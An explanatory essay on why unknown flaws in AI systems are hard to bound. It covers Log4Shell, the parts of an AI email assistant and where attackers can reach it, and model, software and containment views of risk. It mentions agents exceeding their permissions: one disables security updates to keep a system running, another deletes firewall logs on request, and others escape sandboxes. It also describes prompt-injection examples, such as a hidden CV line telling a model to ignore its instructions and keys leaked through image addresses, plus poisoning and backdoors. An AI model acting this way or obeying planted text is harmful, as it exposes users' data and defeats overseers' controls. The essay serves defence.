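# Zero-day vulnerabilities in AI systems and why their unknown flaws are hard to bound

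## What a zero-day is, what an AI system consists of, and what bounding its flaws means

A zero-day is a vulnerability that is unknown to the people who could fix it, or that they know about but have not yet fixed when someone first exploits it. The name refers to the zero days they have had to prepare a fix. Security engineers have long dealt with zero-days in operating systems, browsers and network equipment. AI systems raise the problem in a new form because they combine ordinary software with a model, a very large set of numbers that nobody wrote by hand. Bounding a system's unknown flaws means stating a justified upper limit on them, and the question is whether this is harder for AI systems than for conventional software.

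### Vulnerabilities, exploits and patches

A vulnerability is a weakness in a product that lets someone break its confidentiality (by reading what they should not), its integrity (by changing what they should not) or its availability (by stopping it from working). This definition follows the *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) of the CVE Program, which runs CVE, the public catalogue that gives each known vulnerability an identifier. An exploit is a method or piece of code that uses a vulnerability. A patch is a change to the product that removes the vulnerability. A vulnerability can remain in a product for years without an exploit, and a patch protects only the machines on which it is installed.

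Definitions of "zero-day" vary slightly. *Zero-Day Attack*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute NIST, covers any attack on a previously unknown vulnerability in hardware, firmware or software. *Zero-day (zero-hour) attack or threat*, from Virginia's state technology agency VITA, also includes flaws that have no fix, even if they are already known. *Look What You Made Us Patch*, by Google threat analysts (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), is stricter and counts only flaws that attackers exploited before a patch was public. It reports 90 in 2025, 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023. These totals include only cases that somebody detected and disclosed, so they give a minimum for the true number but no upper limit.

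### The life of one flaw

Log4j is a free component that Java programs use to keep logs, the running records of what a program does. Developers have built it into thousands of other packages. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022) gives an unusually complete history of the Log4j flaw known as Log4Shell. It was the first inquiry by the board, a panel the US government set up to study major security incidents.

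The Log4j flaw began as a feature that a contributor proposed in July 2013, to let Log4j look up data through a Java directory service. The volunteers who maintain Log4j reviewed the code and accepted it. Under some settings, certain text in a log message could start a lookup, and the code did not guard against lookups that led to an attacker's server. Because programs routinely log text that strangers send them, an attacker could make a program fetch code from that server and run it.

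More than eight years passed before anyone reported this. On 24 November 2021 a security engineer at Alibaba Cloud emailed a description and a working demonstration to the Apache Software Foundation, the non-profit behind Log4j. Usually the finder and the developer then agree to an embargo, keeping the details private until a fix is ready. Apache judged an embargo impractical because Log4j was so widely used, and its developers discussed the fix in public from 29 November. They added it to the code on 5 December and tagged a trial version the next day, without a security notice. On 9 December a Chinese security firm posted a partly obscured picture of a working exploit, and reports of attacks appeared on Twitter. Apache released the fix earlier than planned, on 10 December, together with the CVE entry. US government analysts rated the flaw 10 out of 10 for severity.

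By the definition above, Log4Shell was a zero-day for at least about a day. One company traced exploitation back to 1 December but thought it looked like testing of the engineer's demonstration. The Board found no other sign of exploitation before 9 December. Under NIST's wording this is less clear, because Apache had by then known of the flaw for two weeks.

Within days of the fix, researchers found further vulnerabilities in Log4j, and Apache issued three more upgrades before the end of December. Nobody had a list of the products that contained Log4j, so each organisation had to search its own systems; one US cabinet department spent 33,000 hours on the response. The Cyber Safety Review Board expected vulnerable copies to survive for a decade or longer, and four years on, that looks right. According to Sonatype's *Exploring Unnecessary Risk*, developers downloaded Log4j nearly 300 million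 times in 2025 from the main public Java component store, and about 13% of those downloads still contained the flaw. These figures show that the old versions persist, but they don't measure how many systems are open to attack. Sonatype, which sells tools for managing such components, blames components that nobody revisits once they work and components that arrive inside other components with no clear owner. Installing patches also carries risks. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) lists outages at Microsoft, the US Federal Aviation Administration and JPMorgan Chase in November 2026 which suggest that hurried patching is breaking systems.

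AI has since shortened two of these stages. One is the embargo. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a developer whose AI agents found an exploit from a rough idea of what the flaw concerned, well before the public patch. The other is the patch gap, the time between a fix's publication and its arrival on users' machines. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM 5.3, an openly available model, the fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet shipped. The model built working attacks on all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October 2026, for about $1,000 of computing each, although preparing the experiment cost more than $100,000. Against the most recent versions, it also needed a second, unpublished flaw. Similar attempts on Google's Chrome failed, but defenders can no longer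 count on having weeks between a published fix and a working exploit.

### No agreed meaning for "AI zero-day"

The term is even looser when applied to AI. In a commentary for the trade publication Dark Reading, McInerney wrote that the security industry has no consensus on what an "AI zero-day" is. His examples include leaks of training data and prompt injection, in which someone places text in material a model reads and the model treats it as an instruction. Soon after the release of ChatGPT, the security firm Protect AI had used "AI Zero Days" to mean vulnerabilities in the chain of software and components from which developers build machine-learning systems. TrendAI's *Introducing ÆSIR*, which announces the vendor's tool for finding flaws, uses "zero-day vulnerabilities in AI infrastructure" to refer to entries in the CVE catalogue for products from NVIDIA, Tencent and others.

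The Zero Day Initiative's advisory *(0Day) Ollama downloadBlob Improper Validation of Array Index Denial-of-Service Vulnerability* (2026) describes a flaw in Ollama, a popular program for running models on one's own machines. The initiative reported the flaw to the vendor in May 2025 and published it in July 2026 without a fix. The label "0Day" refers to the missing fix, whether or not anyone has exploited the flaw.

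Two people who disagree about how common AI zero-days are may be counting different things. A crash in a server program and a sentence that misleads a model have different causes and need different fixes. Specialists disagree about whether the second kind of flaw counts as a vulnerability.

### What an AI system consists of

*Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) treats the AI as one component of a larger system of software and hardware. Suppose, for example, that a firm sets up an email assistant for its staff. It downloads an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights for others to run, and runs it on its own machines with open-source software. The assistant reads incoming mail, searches the firm's files and can send messages.

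The model at its centre works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with its own number. Given a sequence of tokens, the model calculates a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats the calculation. The model's weights, often many billions of numbers, determine the probabilities it calculates for a given sequence.

Training sets the weights, which start at random values. The developer's software runs the model on a stretch of real text and compares its probabilities with the token that came next. The usual measure of error is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct token, so the error is 0.69 if *p* was one half and 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. The software then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats the process over an enormous quantity of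 text. Later rounds train the model to follow instructions and to refuse some requests. No programmer writes a rule such as "ignore orders that arrive inside an email" at any stage, so nobody can point to a line of code where the rule is missing.

A model needs ordinary software to carry out actions such as sending an email. The model produces text in an agreed format that specifies a tool and what to do with it, and the software recognises the format and runs the tool.

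| Layer | What it is | Where the email assistant's comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The text and other material used in training | The model's developer, who took much of it from strangers |
| Weights | The learned numbers | The developer's training run |
| Model file | The file that stores the weights, sometimes with code | A public repository |
| Inference server | The software that loads the weights and answers requests with them | An open-source project |
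| Libraries | Outside code that the server needs in order to run | Many other projects |
| Tools | Functions the model may call, here file search and sending mail | The firm itself |

Smith and Ingram add the run-time environment and the hardware beneath all of this. The firm controls the making of only the last of the six layers in the table.

### Where an attacker can reach the email assistant

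The text of incoming email is the most exposed entry point, since anyone who knows an address can write to it. The firm's instructions, the employee's request and the stranger's email all reach the model as one sequence of tokens, and nothing in the model's computation guarantees that it will only summarise the email and not follow instructions in it. Log4Shell had a similar cause, in that text a program should only have recorded triggered an action.

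Attachments involve a different layer, because a library has to decode an image before a model can process it. *CVE-2026-22778*, an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, describes a flaw in vLLM, a widely used open-source inference server. An invalid image caused an error message that revealed a memory address. This cut the number of guesses an attacker needed to find the program's layout in memory from four billion to about eight. Combined with a separate flaw in an image decoder, the leak could let the attacker run code on the server. An attacker who can only email the assistant might never see the error message, so the whole chain might not work against it, but the image would still reach the decoder.

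The files the assistant searches are another entry point. An employee may have saved a document from outside months ago, and its text reaches the model whenever a search retrieves it. Smith and Ingram cite a flaw of this kind in Microsoft 365 Copilot, where documents retrieved to guide the model could lead to data theft. Employees' requests are also an entry point, since an employee may try a jailbreak, an input that makes a model do what its developer trained it to refuse.

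The inference server also accepts requests over a network. If the firm leaves it open to the internet, an attacker needs no email. Cyera's *Bleeding Llama* (2026) describes a flaw in Ollama that let anyone who could reach the server read parts of its memory without logging in, and estimates that about 300,000 servers are exposed to the internet. The leaked memory can include fragments of other users' conversations, according to Indusface's *Bleeding Llama (CVE-2026-7482)*. Indusface also reports that Cyera's researcher warned Ollama in February 2026 about releasing the fix without marking it as a security update. Operators who saw only a routine new version would have had little reason to install it quickly.

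Other entry points exist before the assistant answers its first request. A model file can carry code that runs when someone loads it, and Smith and Ingram report that researchers found more than 100 malicious models on the sharing platform Hugging Face in early 2024. A setting that forbids such code helps only if the server enforces it, and NVD's *CVE-2026-27893* records that several versions of vLLM ignored the setting in two places. Libraries enter the system at installation and with each update, and a flaw in one can expose the assistant, as Log4j's flaw exposed other products. The earliest entry point is the training data. Someone may have tampered with it (data poisoning) long before the firm chose the model, perhaps to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that stays hidden until a particular input appears.

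The attack surface also includes the ways data can leave the system, and the obvious one here is the tool that sends email. An attacker who misleads the model can try to make it find a confidential file and email it to an outside address, using only functions the firm installed on purpose.

### What it means to bound the flaws

Calling a system's flaws "bounded" may mean that there is a limit on its entry points, on its undiscovered flaws or on the damage those flaws can cause. These limits are largely independent.

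The last few paragraphs listed the email assistant's entry points. With enough care a firm can make such a list nearly complete, though the libraries make it long. But the list does not limit what can come through each entry point. An email of 1,000 tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000, can take 10^5,000 different forms. In principle the same is true of any program that accepts text, so the number alone does not set AI apart. How well engineers can bound a system's flaws depends on whether they can reason about whole classes of input at once or have to try inputs one at a time.

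A limit on undiscovered flaws is a claim about what remains after people have looked. It might be a maximum number of vulnerabilities still in the inference server's code, but for the model a probability is more natural, such as a less than one in a million chance that a hostile email will make the assistant send out a file. Either claim requires inferring what people haven't examined from what they have, and an estimate based on ordinary email can fail against an attacker who searches for the one email that works.

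The firm can limit the damage without knowing the flaws. If its mail gateway blocks every message from the assistant to an outside address, an email that completely misleads the model still cannot make it send files to a stranger. But the limit has to be outside the part that fails. An instruction not to write to strangers is processed by the same model, which may be misled into ignoring it. Even the gateway does not help if an attacker takes over the inference server through an image decoder and that server has its own internet connection.

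Comparing AI's dependencies with those of other software mainly concerns entry points, and partly how many flaws lie behind them. Four questions concern undiscovered flaws: how far anyone can bound the flaws in conventional software, whether engineers can inspect or verify a model as they can code, what testing can establish, and whether anyone can detect corrupted training data. Reporting and repair also concern undiscovered flaws, because finding a flaw lowers the number that remain only if someone can then remove it. The record of real attacks shows which entry points attackers have used and what harm followed, while containment concerns only the damage.

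## Three views of where the danger lies

Security specialists disagree about which part of a system like the email assistant should worry its owner most. Some worry most about the model, because a learned model has flaws that nobody can list (the model view). Others expect attackers to get in through ordinary software, as they do in other systems (the software view). Still others think the owner should limit the damage any flaw can do, predictable or not (the containment view).

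People often hold more than one of these views. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government body that advises British organisations on computer security, combines the model view with the containment view. Bruce Schneier, an American security technologist, has argued for all three at different times.

### The model view: flaws that nobody can list

The NCSC set out its argument in December 2025 in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an essay by David C, the agency's technical director for platforms research. David C thinks it is dangerous to treat prompt injection as a new version of SQL injection, as many web security specialists had done. The profession has known about SQL injection for nearly 30 years and knows how to fix it.

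Programs use a language called SQL to send commands to many databases. Suppose a shop's website lets customers look up their orders by surname. A careless programmer writes a command with a gap between two quotation marks, and the program pastes in whatever the customer types. If that text contains a quotation mark, the database treats it as the end of the surname and reads the rest as part of the command. A stranger can use this to read or change the whole database, and sometimes to run code on its server.

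Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection. The program sends the database a command with a marked blank in it, and sends the surname separately. The database fixes what the command does before filling in the blank, so it can only compare the surname with the ones it has stored. This holds for every possible surname, including those no tester has tried. But programmers have to use parameterised queries, and for years many didn't. David C dates the peak of SQL injection to around 2010, and writes that it became rare on websites only after a decade of break-ins had led to better defaults.

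Unlike a database query with marked blanks for user input, a language model's prompt has no separate places for instructions and data. In David C's example of prompt injection, a recruiter's system tells a model to score whether a CV meets the firm's requirements, and a candidate has hidden a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the interview. The model computes only P(*t*ₙ₊₁ | *t*₁, …, *t*ₙ), the probability of the next token given those so far, and the recruiter's instruction and the candidate's CV are both part of that sequence. A developer can put markers around the CV, but the markers are also tokens, so they can make the model much less likely to obey the hidden line but can't rule it out.

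Other defences have the same limit. Developers train models to prioritise instructions over text in the data that looks like instructions, and they build detectors for hostile text. David C describes these as attempts to add a distinction between instructions and data to a technology that lacks one. Any remaining risk matters because attackers can try again. If training cuts the chance that a hostile email works from one in ten to one in 10,000, an attacker who sends 10,000 different emails, each with that chance independently of the others, still has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. By contrast, an attacker gains nothing by sending more surnames to a parameterised query. Filters that block known hostile phrases are even weaker, because attackers can reword the phrases endlessly.

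Schneier and the computer scientist Barath Raghavan reached a similar conclusion two months earlier, in *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem* (2025). They wrote that language models have no mechanism for marking which tokens carry authority, and that every proposed remedy gives attackers something new to exploit. Attackers can write the delimiters that developers use, claim a high rank when developers rank instructions by importance, and mislead a second model that checks the first. Ariel Fogel, a researcher at the firm Pillar Security, also called the problem architectural and unsolved, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026).

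David C mostly hedges this argument, writing that there is "a good chance" that prompt injection will never have a proper fix like the one for SQL injection, but in one place says without qualification that the risk "can't be mitigated". The reasoning supports only the hedged claim, because it shows that present language models lack a boundary between instructions and data but doesn't rule out a future design that has one.

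A further argument for the model view is that it is harder to say what counts as a flaw in a model than in ordinary software. Log4j's developers never meant a log message to fetch and run a stranger's code. Once someone showed that it could, it was clear what was wrong and what a repaired version must not do. No document gives the right output for each input to a model. Some developers publish long descriptions of how their models should behave, but these are written in ordinary prose and leave many cases to judgement.

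If an employee tells an email assistant to do whatever a colleague asks in her latest message, the assistant should follow the instructions in that email, but doing so would be a security failure if the employee had asked for a summary instead. No simple rule about obeying emails separates the two cases, and the model handles both with the same computation. Schneier and Raghavan describe the vulnerability in such attacks as "the feature working correctly" rather than a defect.

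Even an AI system that meets its written goal may be unsafe. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by six government security agencies from five countries, gives the example of an AI agent told to keep a system running as much as possible. (An agent is a model that uses tools to carry out a task with little supervision.) The agent might switch off security updates because they require restarts, which would meet its goal but leave the system open to attack. The agencies add that complex models can behave in ways their makers did not foresee, which makes it hard to assess the risks fully before anyone uses them.

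Without a specification, it is hard to set an upper limit on the number of flaws, because people who disagree about whether an output is a flaw cannot agree on a count. The chip maker NVIDIA has argued against giving models CVE entries. But the argument applies more to the model than to the system around it. A system can have a clear rule, such as "No confidential file leaves the firm without an employee's approval", and anyone can check whether the email assistant has broken it.

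### The software view: the usual ways in

Schneier made the opposite case in *Attacking Machine Learning Systems* (2020). Researchers had already made a 3D-printed turtle that an image-recognition system classified as a gun from every angle, and had put stickers on a stop sign so that another system classified it as a speed limit sign. Schneier considered an attacker who instead broke into the computer and swapped the labels "gun" and "turtle". The system would never detect the swap, the attack would be far easier, and it would still work if researchers made models immune to misleading images.

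Schneier reasoned from the fact that AI systems run on computers. Training data is stored in memory, the computer runs an operating system, and a network connects it to the internet. An attacker who wants a copy of a model can reconstruct it from its answers to carefully chosen questions, but could also break into the machine that stores the weights. An attacker who wants the training data can try to infer it from the model's outputs, or can exploit an unpatched vulnerability. Schneier expected the conventional attack to be easier in both cases, and concluded that most attacks on AI systems would not target the learned part.

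Schneier's evidence came from cryptography. Academic researchers have spent decades finding weaknesses in ciphers, the mathematical procedures that scramble messages. Except in special cases, attackers rarely use those weaknesses, because the software, hardware and people around a cipher are much less secure than the cipher itself. Researchers call a cipher broken when they know an attack faster than trying every key. Even a broken cipher often remains usable, because repeatedly breaking the mathematics takes more effort than breaking into the computers.

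Schneier also explained where the comparison with cryptography fails. Cryptography rests on sound mathematics, while he called machine learning in 2020 "a sloppy misunderstood mess". An attacker can also mislead a model just by giving it an input, which is how its owner intended people to use it. This is safer for the attacker than breaking into a network, and it may be easier to repeat against many targets. Schneier still expected the science to settle down, as cryptography had after the 1990s, leaving the surrounding software as the weakest link.

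These reservations matter more now than in 2020. A system that labels road signs cannot send out anyone's files, but the email assistant reads text from strangers and has tools to act on it. Schneier's position has shifted accordingly, and in *We Are Still Unable to Secure LLMs from Malicious Inputs* (2025) he wrote that there were "zero agentic AI systems" secure against prompt injection. The older claim about how attackers choose can still be true, because even when a model is easy to mislead, the server it runs on may be easier to break into.

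AI may also be making attacks on conventional software easier. In *AI Doesn't Have to Go Rogue to Break the World*, Schneier (2026) ranks people hacking AI systems below two other concerns: people using AI to hack, and AI systems that hack on their own. Both would threaten the ordinary software in an AI system as much as any other software.

The six agencies take a position close to the software view in their advice on how to organise security work. They write that "AI systems are fundamentally IT systems", exposed to many of the same threats, and that organisations should handle AI security within their existing security programmes. But they also consider systems built around AI agents harder to secure than traditional ones, because a failure in one component can spread through the others.

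### Do attackers use the methods that researchers study?

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) approaches the matter from the attackers' side. Its title refers to a technique that dominates academic work on misleading models. Suppose a program scores web pages for signs of phishing, the use of fake pages to steal passwords. The simplest such program multiplies each measured feature of the page by a weight *w*ᵢ and adds up the results. If an attacker shifts every feature by a small amount ε in whichever direction lowers the score, the score falls by ε × Σ|*w*ᵢ|. With 1,000 features, weights averaging 0.1 in size and a shift of 0.01, the score falls by 1, although no single feature has changed noticeably. In a larger model, the effect of each feature depends on all the other features, so the attacker has to calculate the effects afresh for each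 page. The list of these effects is the gradient.

The idea for the paper came from a research seminar in Germany in July 2022, where people from industry kept saying that "real attackers guess". Apruzzese and colleagues first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI, and found no incident that involved gradients. They then obtained data from a security company whose phishing detector used deep learning, a neural network with many layers. In July 2022, the detector could not confidently classify some 9,000 pages, so human experts had to check them.

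Most of these pages were unlike anything in the detector's training data. The researchers looked closely at a few of the others and found decades-old evasion techniques. In the slides for a 2023 conference talk, they wrote that such techniques can still get past modern systems.

Their second case was Facebook's spam detection, which has several layers, each combining machine learning with other methods. The first layers block attacks that depend on volume, such as sending thousands of slightly different messages to see which get through. Few messages reach the last layer, where most of the deep learning takes place. The system also doesn't respond immediately, so a spammer learns little from each attempt. Many academic attacks assume that the attacker can freely query a single model, which a spammer on Facebook can't do.

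The third case concerned the resources an attack requires. In a 2021 contest, teams had to get phishing pages past a detector they could not inspect, using as few attempts as possible. The winning team needed 320 attempts but submitted last, while the third-placed team needed 608 and submitted first. Both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. Researchers usually measure the resources an attack requires by counting attempts, but the third-placed team may have needed less time. Apruzzese and colleagues also reviewed 88 papers on attacking or defending models, published at the four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Three gave a cost in money, and none counted human effort.

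Near the end of the talk, the researchers asked again whether real attackers compute gradients, and answered, "We cannot prove it (yet)." An incident database contains only what somebody noticed and reported, so an attack that worked perfectly might not be in it. They also argued more generally that attackers choose the easiest method that reaches their goal, so a defence that stops only unsophisticated attackers is still worth having.

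Others have since applied the argument to particular fields. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that gradient attacks are impractical against systems that watch network traffic for intruders, because outsiders can't access or query the model. Neither reason carries over well to the email assistant. Its weights are public, so anyone can download them and calculate gradients, and anyone can send it an email.

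The findings of Apruzzese and colleagues only partly support the software view. They found that attackers use simple means, whereas Schneier predicted that attackers would go through ordinary software. A criminal who redesigns a phishing page to get past a detector is using simple means against a model. Prompt injection is even simpler, since it can take just one sentence of plain English. If real attackers guess, they should be drawn to a system that anyone can attack by guessing at sentences. The paper is evidence against focusing too much on mathematically refined attacks, but it doesn't show that models are safe from crude ones.

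### The containment view: limit what any flaw can do

David C's essay claims that prompt injection may have no cure and proposes thinking of the model as a confused deputy, an old term in computer security for a program that an attacker tricks into using authority the attacker lacks. Programmers can usually repair a confused deputy, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises designers to assume that the trick will sometimes work. The worst outcome is then whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the model's tools.

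The firm chose the email assistant's tools, so it can work out the worst a hostile email could make the assistant do with them. The safeguards should be what David C calls deterministic, meaning ordinary code that gives the same result however persuasive the text was. The mail gateway's block on outside addresses is one example.

The six agencies describe a case in which such a safeguard is missing. A company gives an AI agent the job of installing security patches and lets it write to every part of the file system. An employee with no special authority asks it to apply a patch and also to clean up the firewall logs, which might show an intrusion. The agent does both, because its permissions allow both. A better model might have noticed that the request was odd, but withholding permission to delete logs would have protected them even if the model noticed nothing. Under what security engineers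 call the principle of least privilege, each part of a system gets only the access that its task requires.

David C quotes a rule from an online exchange between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. Under that rule, when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A stranger who emails a firm cannot search its files, so the firm's assistant should not be able to search them while it handles the stranger's email.

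Schneier, Brodt and colleagues (2026), in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, extend the idea to attacks with several stages. They object that the term "prompt injection" suggests a single weakness, when attacks on language models have come to resemble malicious software. They divide an attack into seven steps:

- initial access, when the hostile text reaches the model;
- privilege escalation, when the attacker gains powers that the system was supposed to withhold;
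- reconnaissance, a search for what the system can reach;
- persistence, which keeps the attack alive after the first conversation ends;
- command and control, a channel for sending further orders;
- lateral movement, the spread to other systems;
- action on the objective, such as stealing data.

A defender who assumes the first step will succeed can still break the chain at any of the other six. The authors recommend doing this partly by restricting what an agent may do, as quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's summary of the essay.

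The NCSC gave similar advice in August 2026, after several incidents in which AI models took unauthorised actions. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (2026), the agency told organisations not to rely solely on safeguards built into a model. For riskier uses, it recommended running agents in a sandbox, a closed-off environment that blocks network connections by default and allows only those the task needs. It also asked organisations to count every password and access key an agent holds as part of its "blast radius", the area a failure could damage, and to make sure they can stop an agent at once.

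Supporters of this approach acknowledge two difficulties. The first is that the limits are themselves software. The NCSC warned that agents may discover weaknesses in the controls around them and escape from the sandbox. Containment therefore depends on how well engineers can bound the flaws in conventional code, though there is much less to check in a mail gateway's rules than in an inference server and all its libraries. The second is that the designer has to find every way out. Schneier's 2025 essay describes an attack that required a model to search someone's online files for secret keys and add them to the web address of an image. Loading the image sends the keys to the attacker's server as part of the address, so blocking outgoing email would not have stopped the attack.

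The other difficulty is that restricting the assistant makes it less useful. If it cannot search the firm's files while handling a stranger's email, it cannot look up a price for a new customer. Schneier and Raghavan argue that AI agents must read untrusted sources to be useful, so their owners choose to let in material that may come from an attacker. David C accepts that this reasoning rules out some products, and that a language model may be the wrong choice where the remaining risk is too high. The six agencies go further and recommend AI agents only for low-risk tasks that involve nothing sensitive.

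### What each view predicts

If the model view is right, attackers who study each new defence should keep finding inputs that defeat it, even if developers make attacks rarer and harder. A design change that ended a whole class of attacks, like the one that addressed SQL injection, and withstood years of determined attempts to break it would mean that the NCSC had been too pessimistic. A few months without new attacks after a model's release would be much weaker evidence.

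If the software view is right, incidents should come from familiar weaknesses such as memory errors, servers without passwords, files that run code when opened, and stolen access keys. Investigators should be able to explain most break-ins without mentioning what the model had learned. A run of serious thefts from fully patched, properly configured systems, by attackers using only persuasive text, would be strong evidence against this view.

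These two predictions can both come true, because one concerns the flaws that exist and the other concerns the flaws that attackers use. A model could have endless weaknesses that criminals ignore because a poorly secured server is easier to attack. The evidence also depends on how people classify incidents. Suppose a hostile email makes the assistant send out a confidential file. One investigator may record this as a model following a stranger's instructions, and another as a program with too much access, which is among the oldest security weaknesses. Anyone who counts incidents to decide between the model view and the software view has to settle such cases first.

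The containment view implies that in a tightly restricted system, the limit on damage should not depend on how well the model resists attack. A firm could test this by replacing the model in such a system with one that is easier to mislead. More hostile emails would mislead the model, but losses should stay within the same limit. If losses exceeded that limit, or if attackers regularly got past the restrictions, that would be evidence against the view. Harm at a firm that gave its assistant every permission would not count against it, because the prediction applies only to restricted systems.

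### Where the views part

One disagreement is over whether time will solve the problem. In 2020 Schneier expected the security of machine learning to mature as cryptography had. The NCSC doubts that today's language models will ever get the equivalent of a parameterised query, and Schneier and Raghavan wrote in *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) that resistance to prompt injection "requires fundamental advances in AI science". It is unclear whether the boundary between instructions and data is missing because the field is young or because any model that learns to follow instructions in ordinary language will lack one.

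Another question is whether attackers can get the same reward with less effort by going after the servers or the model. How an owner should divide a fixed budget between patching servers and testing the model depends on the answer, which may change as AI gets better at finding bugs and as firms connect their models to more valuable tools.

Supporters of the containment view also disagree about how far a firm can restrict an AI system before the system is no longer worth having, and about whether the code that enforces those restrictions can withstand an attacker who has already taken control of the model.

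## How far unknown flaws can be bounded in conventional software

An image viewer can receive far more possible inputs than a model answering a short question. A 1,000-byte file can take 256^1,000 different values (about 10^2,408), while a 100-token prompt drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000 can take only 10^500. The number of possible inputs therefore does not make unknown flaws harder to bound in AI systems than in conventional software.

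Program code helps engineers by sorting its inputs into groups. Suppose an image decoder reads a picture's width from two bytes of a 1,000-byte file and has room in memory for rows of up to 4,096 pixels. One line of code rejects any file that gives a larger width. That line divides all 10^2,408 possible files into two groups, and a programmer who reads it can see that no accepted file will overrun a row, whatever its other 998 bytes contain. Types also rule out cases. If a variable can hold only a date, the programmer need not consider what happens when it holds a command. A written standard for the image format adds rules that anyone can check the code against.

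Engineers have four main ways to turn this order into a limit on entry points or unknown flaws. Each depends on assumptions, and few products get the full benefit of any of the four.

### Measuring the attack surface

Pratyusa Manadhata and Jeannette Wing, computer scientists then at Carnegie Mellon University, devised a way to measure a program's attack surface. An analyst lists the functions through which data enters or leaves the program, the channels an outsider can connect to, and the stored data an outsider can read or change. Each item's score is the damage it could do divided by the effort of reaching it. For a function, damage depends on the privileges it runs with, and effort depends on the access rights a caller needs.

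Suppose the analyst assigns a value of 5 to administrator privileges and 1 to ordinary ones, and an effort of 1 to anonymous access and 2 to a login. An administrator-level function that anyone can call scores 5, while an ordinary function behind a login scores 0.5. Adding up the scores separately for functions, channels and data gives three totals that a developer can compare between versions.

These totals measure opportunities for attack, not flaws, so one server could contain three flaws and another with the same totals three hundred. The method also assumes a complete list, written by someone who knows what each function can do. Few of the organisations that depended on Log4j would have listed a logging component as an entry point. The measurement is still useful because it shows developers which features create the most opportunities for attack. Removing an unneeded feature also removes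 all its flaws, including any that are still undiscovered.

### Ruling out a whole class of flaw

Programs in C and C++ manage memory largely by hand. If such a program reserves room for 16 characters and copies in 20, the last four overwrite whatever is stored next to that space, and an attacker who controls those characters can sometimes take over the program. Memory-safe languages prevent this. Java checks every array access while the program runs, and Rust's compiler also rejects many dangerous programs before they run. This protection applies even to inputs that no one has tested, just as a parameterised query handles any surname safely.

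Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos (2026) point out in *Vulnerability Abundance* that each programming language makes some classes of vulnerability possible and others impossible. For example, Google reported in 2024 that memory-safety flaws had fallen from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24%, as its developers wrote more of their new code in memory-safe languages.

The guarantee holds only if the compiler and the language's supporting code are correct. It also covers only memory-safe code. Rust lets programmers suspend some of its checks in marked sections, and programs in safe languages often call C or C++ libraries, such as image decoders, for speed. Other classes of flaw also remain, since Java prevented log messages from overrunning an array in Log4j but did not prevent Log4Shell.

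### Proving code correct

A proof can cover much more than one class of flaw. seL4 is a small kernel, the part of an operating system that controls the hardware and keeps programs apart. In 2009 its developers completed a proof that its roughly 8,700 lines of C do what a formal specification requires, and a computer checked every step. The result holds for every sequence of requests a program could make to the kernel. If the proof's assumptions hold, that C code contains no buffer overflows.

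The proof ran to about 200,000 lines, more than 20 for each line of C. No universal checking tool can replace this kind of work, because Rice's theorem rules out any procedure that decides for every possible program whether it has a given property of behaviour. Engineers have to build a proof for each program or keep to code simple enough for automatic tools. They also need a precise statement of what the program should do, and providing one is a large part of the difficulty with proofs about neural networks.

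The original seL4 proof assumed that the compiler, the hardware and some hand-written low-level code worked correctly. Proofs tend to fail at assumptions like these. Böhme (2024) observes in *Guarantees in Security* that even provable security has not stopped attackers from finding flaws, and Böhme (2025) gives an example in *How to Solve Cybersecurity Once and For All*. A cryptographic program should take the same time whatever secret key it processes, since otherwise an attacker can learn about the key by timing the program. Programmers wrote code that met this rule, but modern processors predict which instructions will come next and run them early, which left small timing differences that depended on the secret. Analyzing the code alone would not have revealed this leak, because it came from the processor.

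A proof may also cover the wrong part of a system. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) mentions the theft of $31 million from the Ethereum blockchain platform in July 2017. Researchers had formally verified the protocol, but the flaw was in the code that implemented it.

### Estimating what tests have missed

Developers test most software rather than proving it correct. One testing tool is a fuzzer, a program that generates huge numbers of inputs, often by making random changes to valid files, and monitors how another program handles them. A crash shows that a flaw exists, but a week without one is harder to interpret, and developers have usually relied on experience to decide when to stop fuzzing.

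STADS ("software testing and analysis as discovery of species") borrows a method from ecology. An ecologist who wants to know how many insect species live in a forest can catch only some of the insects, and has to estimate how many species were missed. Böhme treats each test input as a captured insect. Its species is the program's behaviour on that input, such as the path the input takes through the code.

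Suppose that a random test shows behaviour *i* with probability *p*ᵢ. The chance that *n* tests all miss it is (1 − *p*ᵢ)ⁿ. After *n* tests, the chance that the next one shows something new is therefore, on average,

Σ *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)ⁿ,

summed over all behaviours. Nobody knows the *p*ᵢ, so nobody can calculate this directly. But consider the behaviours that appear exactly once. Any of the *n* tests could be the one that shows behaviour *i*, and the other *n* − 1 must miss it, so the expected number of such behaviours is

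Σ *n* *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹.

Dividing by *n* gives the first sum with *n* − 1 in place of *n*, a negligible difference when *n* is large. So if *f*₁ behaviours appeared exactly once, *f*₁/*n* estimates the chance that the next test will show a new behaviour. Statisticians call this the Good-Turing estimate.

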